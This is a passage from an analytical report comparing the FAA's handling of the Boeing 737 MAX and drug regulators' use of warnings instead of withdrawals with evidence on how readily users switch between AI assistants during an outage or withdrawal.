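The FAA's December analysis predicted 15.4 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet unless Boeing repaired MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force. It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and implied more than 2,900 deaths. The House Transportation Committee gave the period for these accidents as 30 years, and Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave it as about 45. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten accidents or fewer, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX.

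The FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly for another seven months, which carried a much smaller risk than the total suggests. Over the committee's 30 years, the estimate works out at roughly one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet had about 240 aircraft at the time of the first crash and was growing by more than 30 a month, so it would have flown about 230 aircraft-years before the repair was due. On the FAA's figures, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 in 40. An agency that believed this might reasonably have hesitated to ground hundreds of aircraft, though many passengers would not have accepted the odds.

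AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. This assumption was the weak point of the calculation. If half the crews failed, the same calculation would predict more than one crash before July. By December the fault had affected two crews. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they were hard to reconcile with a rate of 1%.

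The timing of the first crash was another warning. The MAX had flown at most about 170 aircraft-years by then, and at the estimated rate the chance of a crash so early was about 1 in 55. The estimate could still have been right if the directive had made crews far better at responding, but nobody had tested whether it had. The FAA expected crews to catch the fault, just as the medical device managers in Ball and colleagues' experiment counted on doctors to spot a faulty device.

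Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the December 2018 analysis. The FAA refused to say which other senior officials had known of it. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations for improving it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the analysis with the panel.

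### Three days in March

China was the first major country to ground the aircraft, on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. By the end of 12 March, authorities in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had done the same, and airlines in countries including Brazil, India, Norway and South Korea had stopped flying it. The FAA said that evening that it had found "no systemic performance issues" and had no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours before the United States did.

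On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff showed the FAA that the paths of the two fatal flights were similar. They also reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami immediately recommended a grounding to the FAA's acting head. The agency also cited newly refined satellite data as a reason for grounding the plane.

The FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had the same cause, while other regulators grounded the aircraft until someone could show that the causes were different. The other regulators' approach was better, because two new aircraft had crashed in similar circumstances. But their speed does not prove that they were more independent, since China had no comparable manufacturer to protect and several of the European countries build parts for Airbus, Boeing's competitor.

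### How ambiguous the evidence was

The FAA's defence is stronger for the period after the first crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned the airline from its airspace between 2007 and 2016. A Lion Air mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor, and an earlier crew had survived the same fault. Indonesian investigators took a year to complete their final report. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause when it estimated the risk.

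But the uncertainty was narrower than this suggests. The directive of 7 November explained that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. Dickson later acknowledged in writing that the FAA had already decided by then that MCAS needed a design change. It was still unclear how often pilots would fail to cope. Boeing had evidence on this from its 2012 simulator test, and told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

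The defence therefore excuses the FAA more than Boeing, which was partly responsible for the regulator's ignorance. Even so, the FAA could have asked for such tests before relying on pilots. Regulators had grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in 2013 after two non-fatal battery fires.

### What can be said about commercial motives

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each, or about $2 billion in total. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Boeing's share price rose from $383 shortly before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second. A grounding would have put both the deliveries and the share price at risk.

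These sums show how large the incentive was, but not that it determined Boeing's actions. The clearest documentary evidence of a link is a letter of 30 January 2019, in which Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS. It told the FAA that the software's differences from the older 737 did not affect flight safety. Three months after the crash, Boeing was still defending the training promise it had made to sell the aircraft.

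Boeing's managers also had good reason to fear a second crash. At the November meeting with American's pilots, a Boeing official said that another accident would be worse than the first. Boeing is therefore more likely to have underestimated the danger than to have knowingly accepted it, although wanting the aircraft to keep flying may have made the low estimate easier to believe.

The FAA does not sell aircraft, so lost revenue cannot explain its decision to let the MAX keep flying. The committee blamed regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Nine days before the second crash, FAA managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787 after Boeing appealed. This supports the committee's view, but it does not show that Boeing asked the FAA to keep the MAX flying.

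### The cost to Boeing and the gain to Airbus

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. It kept building the MAX during the grounding, though it cut production from 52 a month to 42 in April 2019. It stopped production only in January 2020, when about 400 finished aircraft were in storage. Airlines lost money too. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, and Boeing paid it compensation.

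Grounding the MAX after the first crash would not have saved most of this money, because the repair would probably have taken just as long. It would have saved 157 lives and left airlines with fewer idle aircraft. A manager who compared only the financial costs might still have chosen to wait, since grounding the aircraft early made a large loss certain, while waiting left some chance of avoiding it.

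Airbus pulled ahead of Boeing in deliveries before it won over many of Boeing's customers. It delivered 863 airliners in 2019 to Boeing's 380, after almost equal totals of 800 and 806 the year before. Much of that gap came from aircraft that Boeing had built but could not hand over. The Indonesian airline Garuda asked to cancel 49 MAX aircraft in March 2019, and the Saudi airline flyadeal dropped a planned MAX order that July and chose Airbus A320neos instead. In June, however, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 MAX aircraft while the model was still grounded. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but by then the pandemic had removed much of the demand for new airliners.

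The MAX had more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers when the FAA certified it in 2017. Those airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, because its customers were already waiting years for an A320neo and switching also meant retraining pilots and mechanics. Boeing was therefore able to keep most of its customers through a 20-month grounding, whereas an AI company's customers would not face such a wait to switch to a competitor.

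### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The charge was for deceiving the FAA about MCAS, not for keeping the aircraft flying after the first crash. Boeing admitted the conspiracy in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. The settlement totaled more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families.

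In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, as the victims' families' lawyer recounts on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. In May 2025, the department made a new agreement that required no guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

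O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. In 2023 he had described Boeing's offence as possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", as reported in The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. An appeals court rejected the families' challenges in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May.

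The two settlements totaled about $3.6 billion, less than a fifth of what Boeing said the crashes had cost it by January 2020. The grounding was a far larger financial threat to Boeing than the punishment for misleading the regulator. Civil claims added to the cost. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

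## Drug withdrawals and warnings used in their place

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash because a written directive told pilots how to cope with the fault. Drug regulators routinely rely on written instructions in the same way. Every useful drug harms some of the people who take it. When a new side effect is discovered, the manufacturer and the regulator can leave the drug on sale and describe the danger on its label, the printed information for doctors and patients. The strongest label warning in the United States is the boxed warning, which describes a life-threatening risk inside a black border. The FDA can require one on plausible evidence, before anyone has proved that the drug causes the harm, according to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*.

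### Years between the first report and withdrawal

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew as harmful, found by searching medical databases, regulators' websites and textbooks. The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the year of the drug's first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more.

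The median delay for drugs launched after 1960 was three years, but part of that improvement is an artefact of the data, which include no withdrawals after 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could therefore appear only if its delay was eight years or less.

The first report that a drug may be harmful is often one doctor's account of a few patients, and regulators would do harm if they removed drugs on that alone. But in 71% of cases, case reports were still the best evidence when the drug was first withdrawn. If companies and regulators had spent the years in between testing the suspicion, better studies should have been available more often. This fits Mao and colleagues' prediction that firms inclined to delay also investigate less, though overstretched regulators could produce the same pattern.

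Reported deaths did not reliably lead to quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015) examined drugs for which death was a stated reason for withdrawal. Of 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 took more than two years.

Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. European countries averaged about six withdrawals each and African countries about one. Onakpoya and colleagues point to weak regulators in much of Africa, but they did not know which drugs each country had approved, so some of the gap may reflect drugs that were never sold there. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2019) found that all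 but one of 137 national lists of priority medicines included at least one drug that another country had withdrawn. Some of these entries are probably sensible. For example, 105 countries still list the antibiotic neomycin, which Bangladesh banned in 1982.

The diabetes drug Rezulin, which could destroy the liver, left the British market in December 1997. In the United States it stayed on sale until March 2000, with its label changed to require more liver tests. David Graham, an FDA scientist whose research contributed to the drug's removal, called these measures "utterly ineffective" in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). He understood that Rezulin was bringing in about $2 million a day. At that rate, the 27 months of sales after the British withdrawal would have brought in more than $1.5 billion.

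### Warnings outnumber withdrawals

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024, the agency had taken some safety action on 130 of them. AJMC, a journal on managed healthcare, reports that 1.4% of the drugs left the market for safety reasons, while about ten times as many (14.5%) gained a new boxed warning. Most side effects do not outweigh a drug's benefits, so many of those warnings were probably the right response.

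A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require safety studies after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the time to a first action across all the drugs, though among those with an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it.

Drugs with close substitutes leave the market sooner after a warning sign than new kinds of drug do, according to *Medical Advances Get More Chances When Safety Issues Arise*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. That is reasonable, because patients lose little when they can take something similar.

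Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026, and attributed 88 of the removals to the manufacturer and 78 to the FDA. The split is rough, since they describe Vioxx as banned although its maker withdrew it. Companies often give no reason for a withdrawal, or a commercial one. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, its manufacturer said it had stopped sales for commercial reasons. A company that describes a withdrawal this way avoids admitting a fault, so lists of safety withdrawals are probably incomplete.

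### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Merck's painkiller Vioxx won FDA approval in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block an enzyme that causes pain and swelling, but they also block one that protects the stomach, so they can cause stomach bleeding. Vioxx blocked only the first enzyme. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its main selling point was safety.

The enzyme that protects the stomach also helps blood to clot. In November 1996, Merck scientists were discussing by email whether older painkillers might prevent some heart attacks, which would make Vioxx look worse by comparison. A few months later, one of them warned that if a planned trial excluded people taking aspirin, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist and former Merck consultant, described these emails to the Senate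 Finance Committee.

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to confirm the benefit to the stomach. For an average of eight months, 4,047 arthritis patients took a high dose of Vioxx and 4,029 took naproxen. The trial excluded people taking aspirin. The table gives the results that the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty presented to the Senate, converted to yearly rates per 1,000 patients.

| Event | Vioxx | Naproxen |
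|---|---|---|
| Major stomach and gut events, such as bleeding | 21 | 45 |
| Heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined | 13.0 | 6.7 |

Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks at about five times the rate of patients taking naproxen. Vioxx might have raised the risk, naproxen might have lowered it, or both. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks to account for all of it. Merck's own scientists had estimated that aspirin, a stronger inhibitor of clotting, reduced the risk by 25% to 30%. If naproxen had reduced it by 30%, Vioxx would still have multiplied the risk by about three and a half.

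Merck's reading had some basis. The rates imply only about 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, too few to measure the ratio precisely. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the senators that a trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no more cardiovascular risk than a placebo after 14 months. But Merck presented a hypothesis as a finding. In September 2001 the FDA called a company press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" "simply incomprehensible".

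When Singh kept asking Merck for more data, a senior vice-president at the company complained to Singh's superiors at Stanford. Singh testified that the threats stopped after a colleague wrote to Merck's chief executive, and that the company answered his requests promptly from then on.

### The 2002 label and the trial Merck did not run

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, and the label changed in April 2002. Singh blamed the 22-month gap on a system in which the FDA had to negotiate the wording with the company. The new label reported the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the high dose, but under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". It included the reassuring Alzheimer's results but omitted two smaller trials that suggested the opposite.

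Graham testified that the label change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, though he gave no figures. Sales held up, and Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion worldwide in 2003, the first full year with the new label. Merck spent $160 million that year on advertising aimed directly at consumers.

A large trial designed to measure heart risk could have settled the matter. Singh cited a New York Times report that Merck had considered one and decided against it. According to a slide for senior executives, there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study" and the study's implied message was "not favorable". Mao and colleagues' model predicts behaviour close to this. Kweder defended the FDA by saying it had made Merck watch for heart problems in its other long-term trials, one of which eventually supplied the answer.

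### Merck withdraws Vioxx

A trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon compared 1,287 patients on an ordinary dose with 1,299 on a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain any difference. Rates of heart attack and stroke began to diverge after 18 months, and reached 10.8 a year per 1,000 patients on Vioxx against 4.8 on the placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004 and announced a worldwide withdrawal three days later.

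Merck withdrew Vioxx before its regulator acted. By Graham's account, FDA managers had seen no remaining safety problem with the drug on 22 September. Merck said that "it would have been possible to continue to market Vioxx" with new labelling, but that other treatments existed and the data raised questions, according to PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004). The announcement cut about $26 billion from the company's market value in early trading. Merck therefore gave up one of its most important products even though it thought a warning might satisfy the regulator.

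The lawsuits followed, as Ben-Shahar's model of recalls predicts. By November 2007 Merck faced about 26,600 lawsuits from 47,000 plaintiffs, and it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle (Associated Press' *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion*, 2007). The average was about $100,000 a plaintiff. Juries had found for Merck in 12 of the first 18 trials, though a court set one of those verdicts aside (Pink Sheet's *Merck’s Novel Vioxx Settlement May Set Standard To Resolve Litigation*), whereas Ben-Shahar's model assumes that every injured user wins after a recall. Analysts had expected a bill of up to $25 billion, and the settlement cost about nine months' profit (California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*). Merck also paid $950 million to resolve criminal and civil cases over its promotion of the drug, according to the Justice Department.

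These sums suggest that waiting may have been profitable. Merck sold Vioxx for another four and a half years after the VIGOR results in March 2000, and those sales were worth about $11 billion at the 2003 rate. The settlements came to $5.8 billion, and an early withdrawal would also have brought lawsuits. Leaving aside legal fees and damage to its reputation, Merck profited from waiting if its margin on Vioxx was more than about half of the price. Graham's lowest estimate of the harm to patients was nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and his estimates from Merck's own trials ranged from 88,000 to 139,000.

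### Why a label change suits the manufacturer

A label change keeps the product on sale and lets the regulator treat the matter as closed. Graham said that at the September meeting, an FDA director asked why he had studied Vioxx and heart attacks when the agency had already changed the label.

A warning also passes the decision to doctors, along with some of the legal risk. Under the duty to warn that Spier analysed, a manufacturer that has warned adequately no longer pays for the injuries. There is a good medical argument for leaving the decision to doctors, because they know the patient's history and the company does not. Vioxx could have been the right choice for someone with a healthy heart and a raised risk of stomach ulcers.

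Many Vioxx users had a higher risk of heart attack than the patients in VIGOR. Psaty cited a study in which 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Naproxen users in ordinary practice had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those in VIGOR. If a high dose of Vioxx multiplied that rate by five, it would cause about 46 extra heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients, while the trial suggested that it would prevent only 24 stomach events. A doctor could make this comparison only if the label stated the danger clearly.

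Like a drug warning, a notice telling chatbot users that answers may be wrong keeps the product in use and leaves someone else to judge the risk. But chatbot users have no doctor to help them do this, and a user whom a chatbot has flattered or misled is badly placed to judge it.

### Avandia and contested evidence

GlaxoSmithKline's Avandia (rosiglitazone) lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials covering nearly 28,000 patients and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia. The confidence interval for that increase ran from 3% to 98%, so the result was barely statistically significant. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that July that the drug increased heart risk. In November the agency added the possible risk to the drug's boxed warning.

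The trials were poorly suited to showing whether Avandia raised the risk of heart attacks, because they were not designed to study heart disease and few patients in them had heart attacks. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later set of 54 Avandia trials, in 15 of which no patient suffered a major cardiovascular event. In two-thirds of the trials, more patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the Avandia group. Patients who drop out are followed for less time, so researchers would probably record fewer heart attacks in the comparison group, which would make Avandia look worse than it was. When other researchers reanalysed Nissen and Wolski's data with different statistical corrections, the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant (*Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*).

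*Rosiglitazone*, a reanalysis of the trials, reports that GlaxoSmithKline's own pooled analysis and the FDA's both supported Nissen and Wolski's findings. Adding interim results from the RECORD trial removed the apparent increase in cardiovascular deaths, but heart attacks were still 35% more likely with rosiglitazone.

RECORD was the study most likely to settle the question. European regulators had requested this long-term heart study in 2000, seven years before the controversy. It followed 4,447 patients and found more heart failure on Avandia but no overall increase in cardiovascular disease or death. The data on heart attacks were inconclusive, according to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*. In 2010, with the same evidence available to both, European regulators took Avandia off the market and the FDA kept it on sale under tight restrictions.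 The FDA then had the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examine RECORD's data, and the institute confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions.

The American decision looks better in hindsight and was defensible at the time, because the evidence was disputed and a trial that could change the answer was already under way when the warning appeared. Merck had no such trial designed for Vioxx. Europe's decision was also reasonable, because many patients could switch to pioglitazone, a related drug that had not raised the same concern about heart attacks. RECORD also did not show that Avandia was free of heart failure risk. In 2019, Charles and colleagues found Avandia still on 18 national lists of essential medicines.

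The warning did little to protect GlaxoSmithKline's sales. Use of Avandia fell steeply in the United States and Europe after Nissen and Wolski published, and fell similarly in two Canadian provinces, according to an earlier study that the company undertook as a commitment to the Canadian regulator. Publicity about a possible danger can drive customers away even when the product stays on sale, which weakens the case for choosing a warning to protect revenue.

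### Whether warnings change prescribing

Warnings on other drugs have had mixed results. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* summarises earlier work showing that safety advisories often reduce use, but mainly by discouraging new prescriptions. Patients already on a drug tend to stay on it. Doctors monitor patients more closely only for a while, which matters for Rezulin because the American approach depended on repeated liver tests. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* cites evidence that many prescribers do not follow boxed warnings, probably because their patients have several illnesses and take several drugs.

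A warning's effect depends on its wording and delivery. UK regulators warned doctors about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia in 2004 and again in 2009. Prescribing in Scotland fell after both warnings, but the evidence of an effect was much stronger for the first. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* attributes the difference to how the regulators designed and distributed the warnings, and notes that warnings work better when they specify what the prescriber should do. By that standard, the 2002 Vioxx label was weak, except for its advice on the high dose.

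Warnings can also reduce a drug's use when the danger is doubtful. Nobody has shown that the asthma drug montelukast causes psychiatric effects. After the FDA put a boxed warning about them on the drug, the monthly trend in its use fell by 0.9 patients per 1,000 relative to similar drugs, according to *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*. If that continued for a year, about 11 fewer patients in every 1,000 would be taking it.

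Use of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell further, dropping by 38% in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, after FDA warnings. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* suggests that lower use may have harmed public health, presumably because some smokers who would have quit did not. The study could not fully separate the FDA's influence from other changes over the period.

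If a warning had cut Vioxx use by 38%, which would be a strong response, Merck would still have sold about $1.5 billion of the drug a year. More than 60% of the extra heart attacks would still have happened, unless the patients who stopped taking it were those at greatest risk.

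## How readily users switch between AI assistants

In the earlier worked example, the AI company permanently lost 2% of its customers when it took its model offline for four weeks. If it had to pay for all the harm its model did, it would withdraw the model as long as it expected to lose fewer than about 3.3% of them. A small difference in the share of customers who leave can decide whether a faulty model stays in service. Managers who fear their rivals assume that many customers would leave, since they could open another assistant in a new browser tab. Surveys, usage records, outages and a boycott help test that assumption, although none of them is the same as a deliberate withdrawal.

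*Multi-homing* means using several competing services at once, so a customer who multi-homes already has a working alternative. A *switching cost* is the money, time or stored work a customer loses by moving to a rival.

### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. They recruited mainly through Reddit forums and professional networks and received 388 responses, though most of their figures come from fewer than 240. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three. Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs were negligible.

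The data don't fully support that conclusion. Nearly four in five respondents used AI daily, and enthusiasts try more products than other people do. Someone who opened Gemini once in six months to compare an answer would also count as using two assistants.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. About four in five had tried a second assistant, close to Awan and colleagues' figure, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

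In the month before Zou's survey, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. If ChatGPT failed, most of its users could switch to a familiar product within minutes, but fewer than half already used a rival routinely.

Even Zou's respondents were probably keener than the average user. A quarter of the ChatGPT users among them paid for it themselves. If a third of American adults use ChatGPT and they paid at the same rate, about 8% of all adults would pay for it. But Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that card records covering 174 million consumers suggest only 2.9% of Americans pay for any AI service.

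Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. They found that 43.5% would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a competitor and 14.5% would stop using AI tools. Only 14 people chose a competitor, so the true share could easily be 10% or 30%. Fewer people should leave over a pause of a few days, because a price rise is permanent.

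In an experiment by Zou, each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their chats out of the company's training data. The experiment did not measure switching costs, because neither plan involved losing old conversations or learning a new product. But it suggests that a fault exposing private chats to other people would drive customers away by itself. In the worked example, a fault that drove away a fifth of customers was enough to make withdrawal profitable.

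### Moving between models on a marketplace

People's actual switching is better evidence than their expectations, and the most detailed public records of it come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API. A customer can try another company's model without signing a new contract or rebuilding an application, and can name a substitute that takes over automatically if the usual model fails. OpenRouter's customers can therefore switch more easily than almost anyone else, so their rate of switching is better treated as an upper limit than as typical.

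Even on OpenRouter, customers often stay with the same company. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined daily use of models on the platform around three launches between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell immediately, but use of competing models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did not visibly change. Google's launches of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to bring in new use instead of taking it from other models.

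This is encouraging for a company considering a rollback. If customers choose a company's models partly because they like that family of models, replacing a faulty version with an earlier one should lose far fewer of them than offering nothing. The evidence is indirect, though, because customers who moved to Claude 3.7 were getting a better model, while a rollback would give them a worse one. Fradkin also found that popular apps used several companies' models at once. In the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, so many of those users already had a replacement set up.

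*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used price changes over 27 weeks to estimate where customers go when a product's price rises. Customers moved about 15 times more strongly to products of the same type, either openly released or proprietary, than to products of the other type. By this estimate, customers leaving Claude would mostly go to OpenAI or Google rather than to a free model they could download.

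Lisk also estimated that a 10% price rise reduces use of a company's products in a given tier by about 8%, which implies that a 25% rise would reduce use by roughly a fifth. By comparison, about 35% of the ChatGPT subscribers in Awan and colleagues' survey said they would switch or give up AI. The gap suggests that people overstate how readily they would leave, although the two groups differ and Lisk's estimate depends on an assumption about the size of the whole market.

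Customers nevertheless drop individual models quickly. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that passed through OpenRouter. The most loyal groups were people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, and only about 40% of them were still active in the fifth month. Later arrivals left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the loyal users had found the first model able to do a particular job and had built their systems around it.

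These figures understate customers' loyalty to companies. They track single models, so a customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Anthropic's next model would count as lost. Activity in certain groups of DeepSeek users also fell and then rose again two or three months after the users started, which suggests that they had tried alternatives and returned. OpenRouter helped produce the study and benefits if developers believe they need many models.

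A company can also lose market share without losing customers. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, estimates in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Over the same six months, weekly use of those models nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but competitors won most of the new traffic. In a market growing this fast, a company that pauses its service may lose more business by failing to attract new customers than by losing existing ones.

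### Where Meta's users went during an outage

An outage resembles a withdrawal more closely than a launch or a price rise does, because everyone loses the product at the same time. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, measured where the users went, using data from 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain who had agreed to let software record every app and website they used.

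Valet compared each person's use during the outage with their use at the same times in other weeks. This gives a substitution rate, which is the number of extra minutes spent on other services for each minute lost on Meta's. Among Americans, the rate was only 0.07 for other social media and 0.06 for other messaging apps. In Spain, the rates were about 0.11 and 0.12. Many Americans put their devices down, and total use fell by 19 minutes, or 13%, over the six hours.

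During the Meta outage, people who had used a rival service in the previous four weeks accounted for nearly all of the switching. They switched at a rate at least ten times that of people who had not. In the United States, people began switching only in the second half of the outage, perhaps because they first waited for Meta to return. A longer outage would probably have led more of them to switch.

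Total use of Meta's services returned to normal after the outage, but the heaviest users did not fully return to their old habits relative to the lightest. Valet divided the panel into thirds by the share of their screen time that had gone to Meta. In the four weeks after the outage, Meta's share of the heaviest third's time fell by 2.6 percentage points relative to the lightest third in the United States and by 2.9 points in Spain. The gap was still widening in the fourth week. TikTok and Snapchat gained the most in the United States.

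Meta's overall loss was much smaller than that gap suggests, because the lightest users spent slightly more of their time on its services afterwards. Averaged across the three groups, Meta's share fell by about 0.3 percentage points from 17.6% in the United States and by less than 0.1 percentage points from 25.2% in Spain. Changes that small could easily have happened without an outage.

The outage may not explain the whole gap between heavy and light users either. People whose use of a service is unusually high in one month tend to use it less in the next. To check for this, Valet sorted people by their use in an earlier fortnight and found a similar result. Former Facebook employee Frances Haugen also testified against the company in the US Senate the day after the outage. Her testimony is unlikely to be the main cause, because the effect was about as large in Spain, where the hearing probably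 attracted less attention.

Researchers could study an AI outage in the same way, by recording what a panel of users did before, during and for some weeks after it, and by separating heavy users and people who already used several assistants from everyone else. They would probably find more switching than Valet did, because a person can move from ChatGPT to Gemini without anyone else moving, whereas a person who leaves Facebook for a rival may find none of their friends there.

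*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. Claude and Grok began to fail shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and ChatGPT at 10:43. OpenAI blamed a routing error and no company has linked the failures, though users displaced from Claude and Grok might have overloaded ChatGPT.

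The incident records show when the services failed but not how many users switched. The best time to measure switching would be the hour or so before ChatGPT failed, when Claude and Grok users could still turn to it. Once all three were down, they had few alternatives, since some Gemini users reported problems too. Customers would have similarly few alternatives if rival companies withdrew their models together, as in the two-firm example.

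### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

On 28 February 2026, OpenAI announced a contract to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it insisted on limits to Claude's use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to boycott ChatGPT, and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company renegotiated parts of it.

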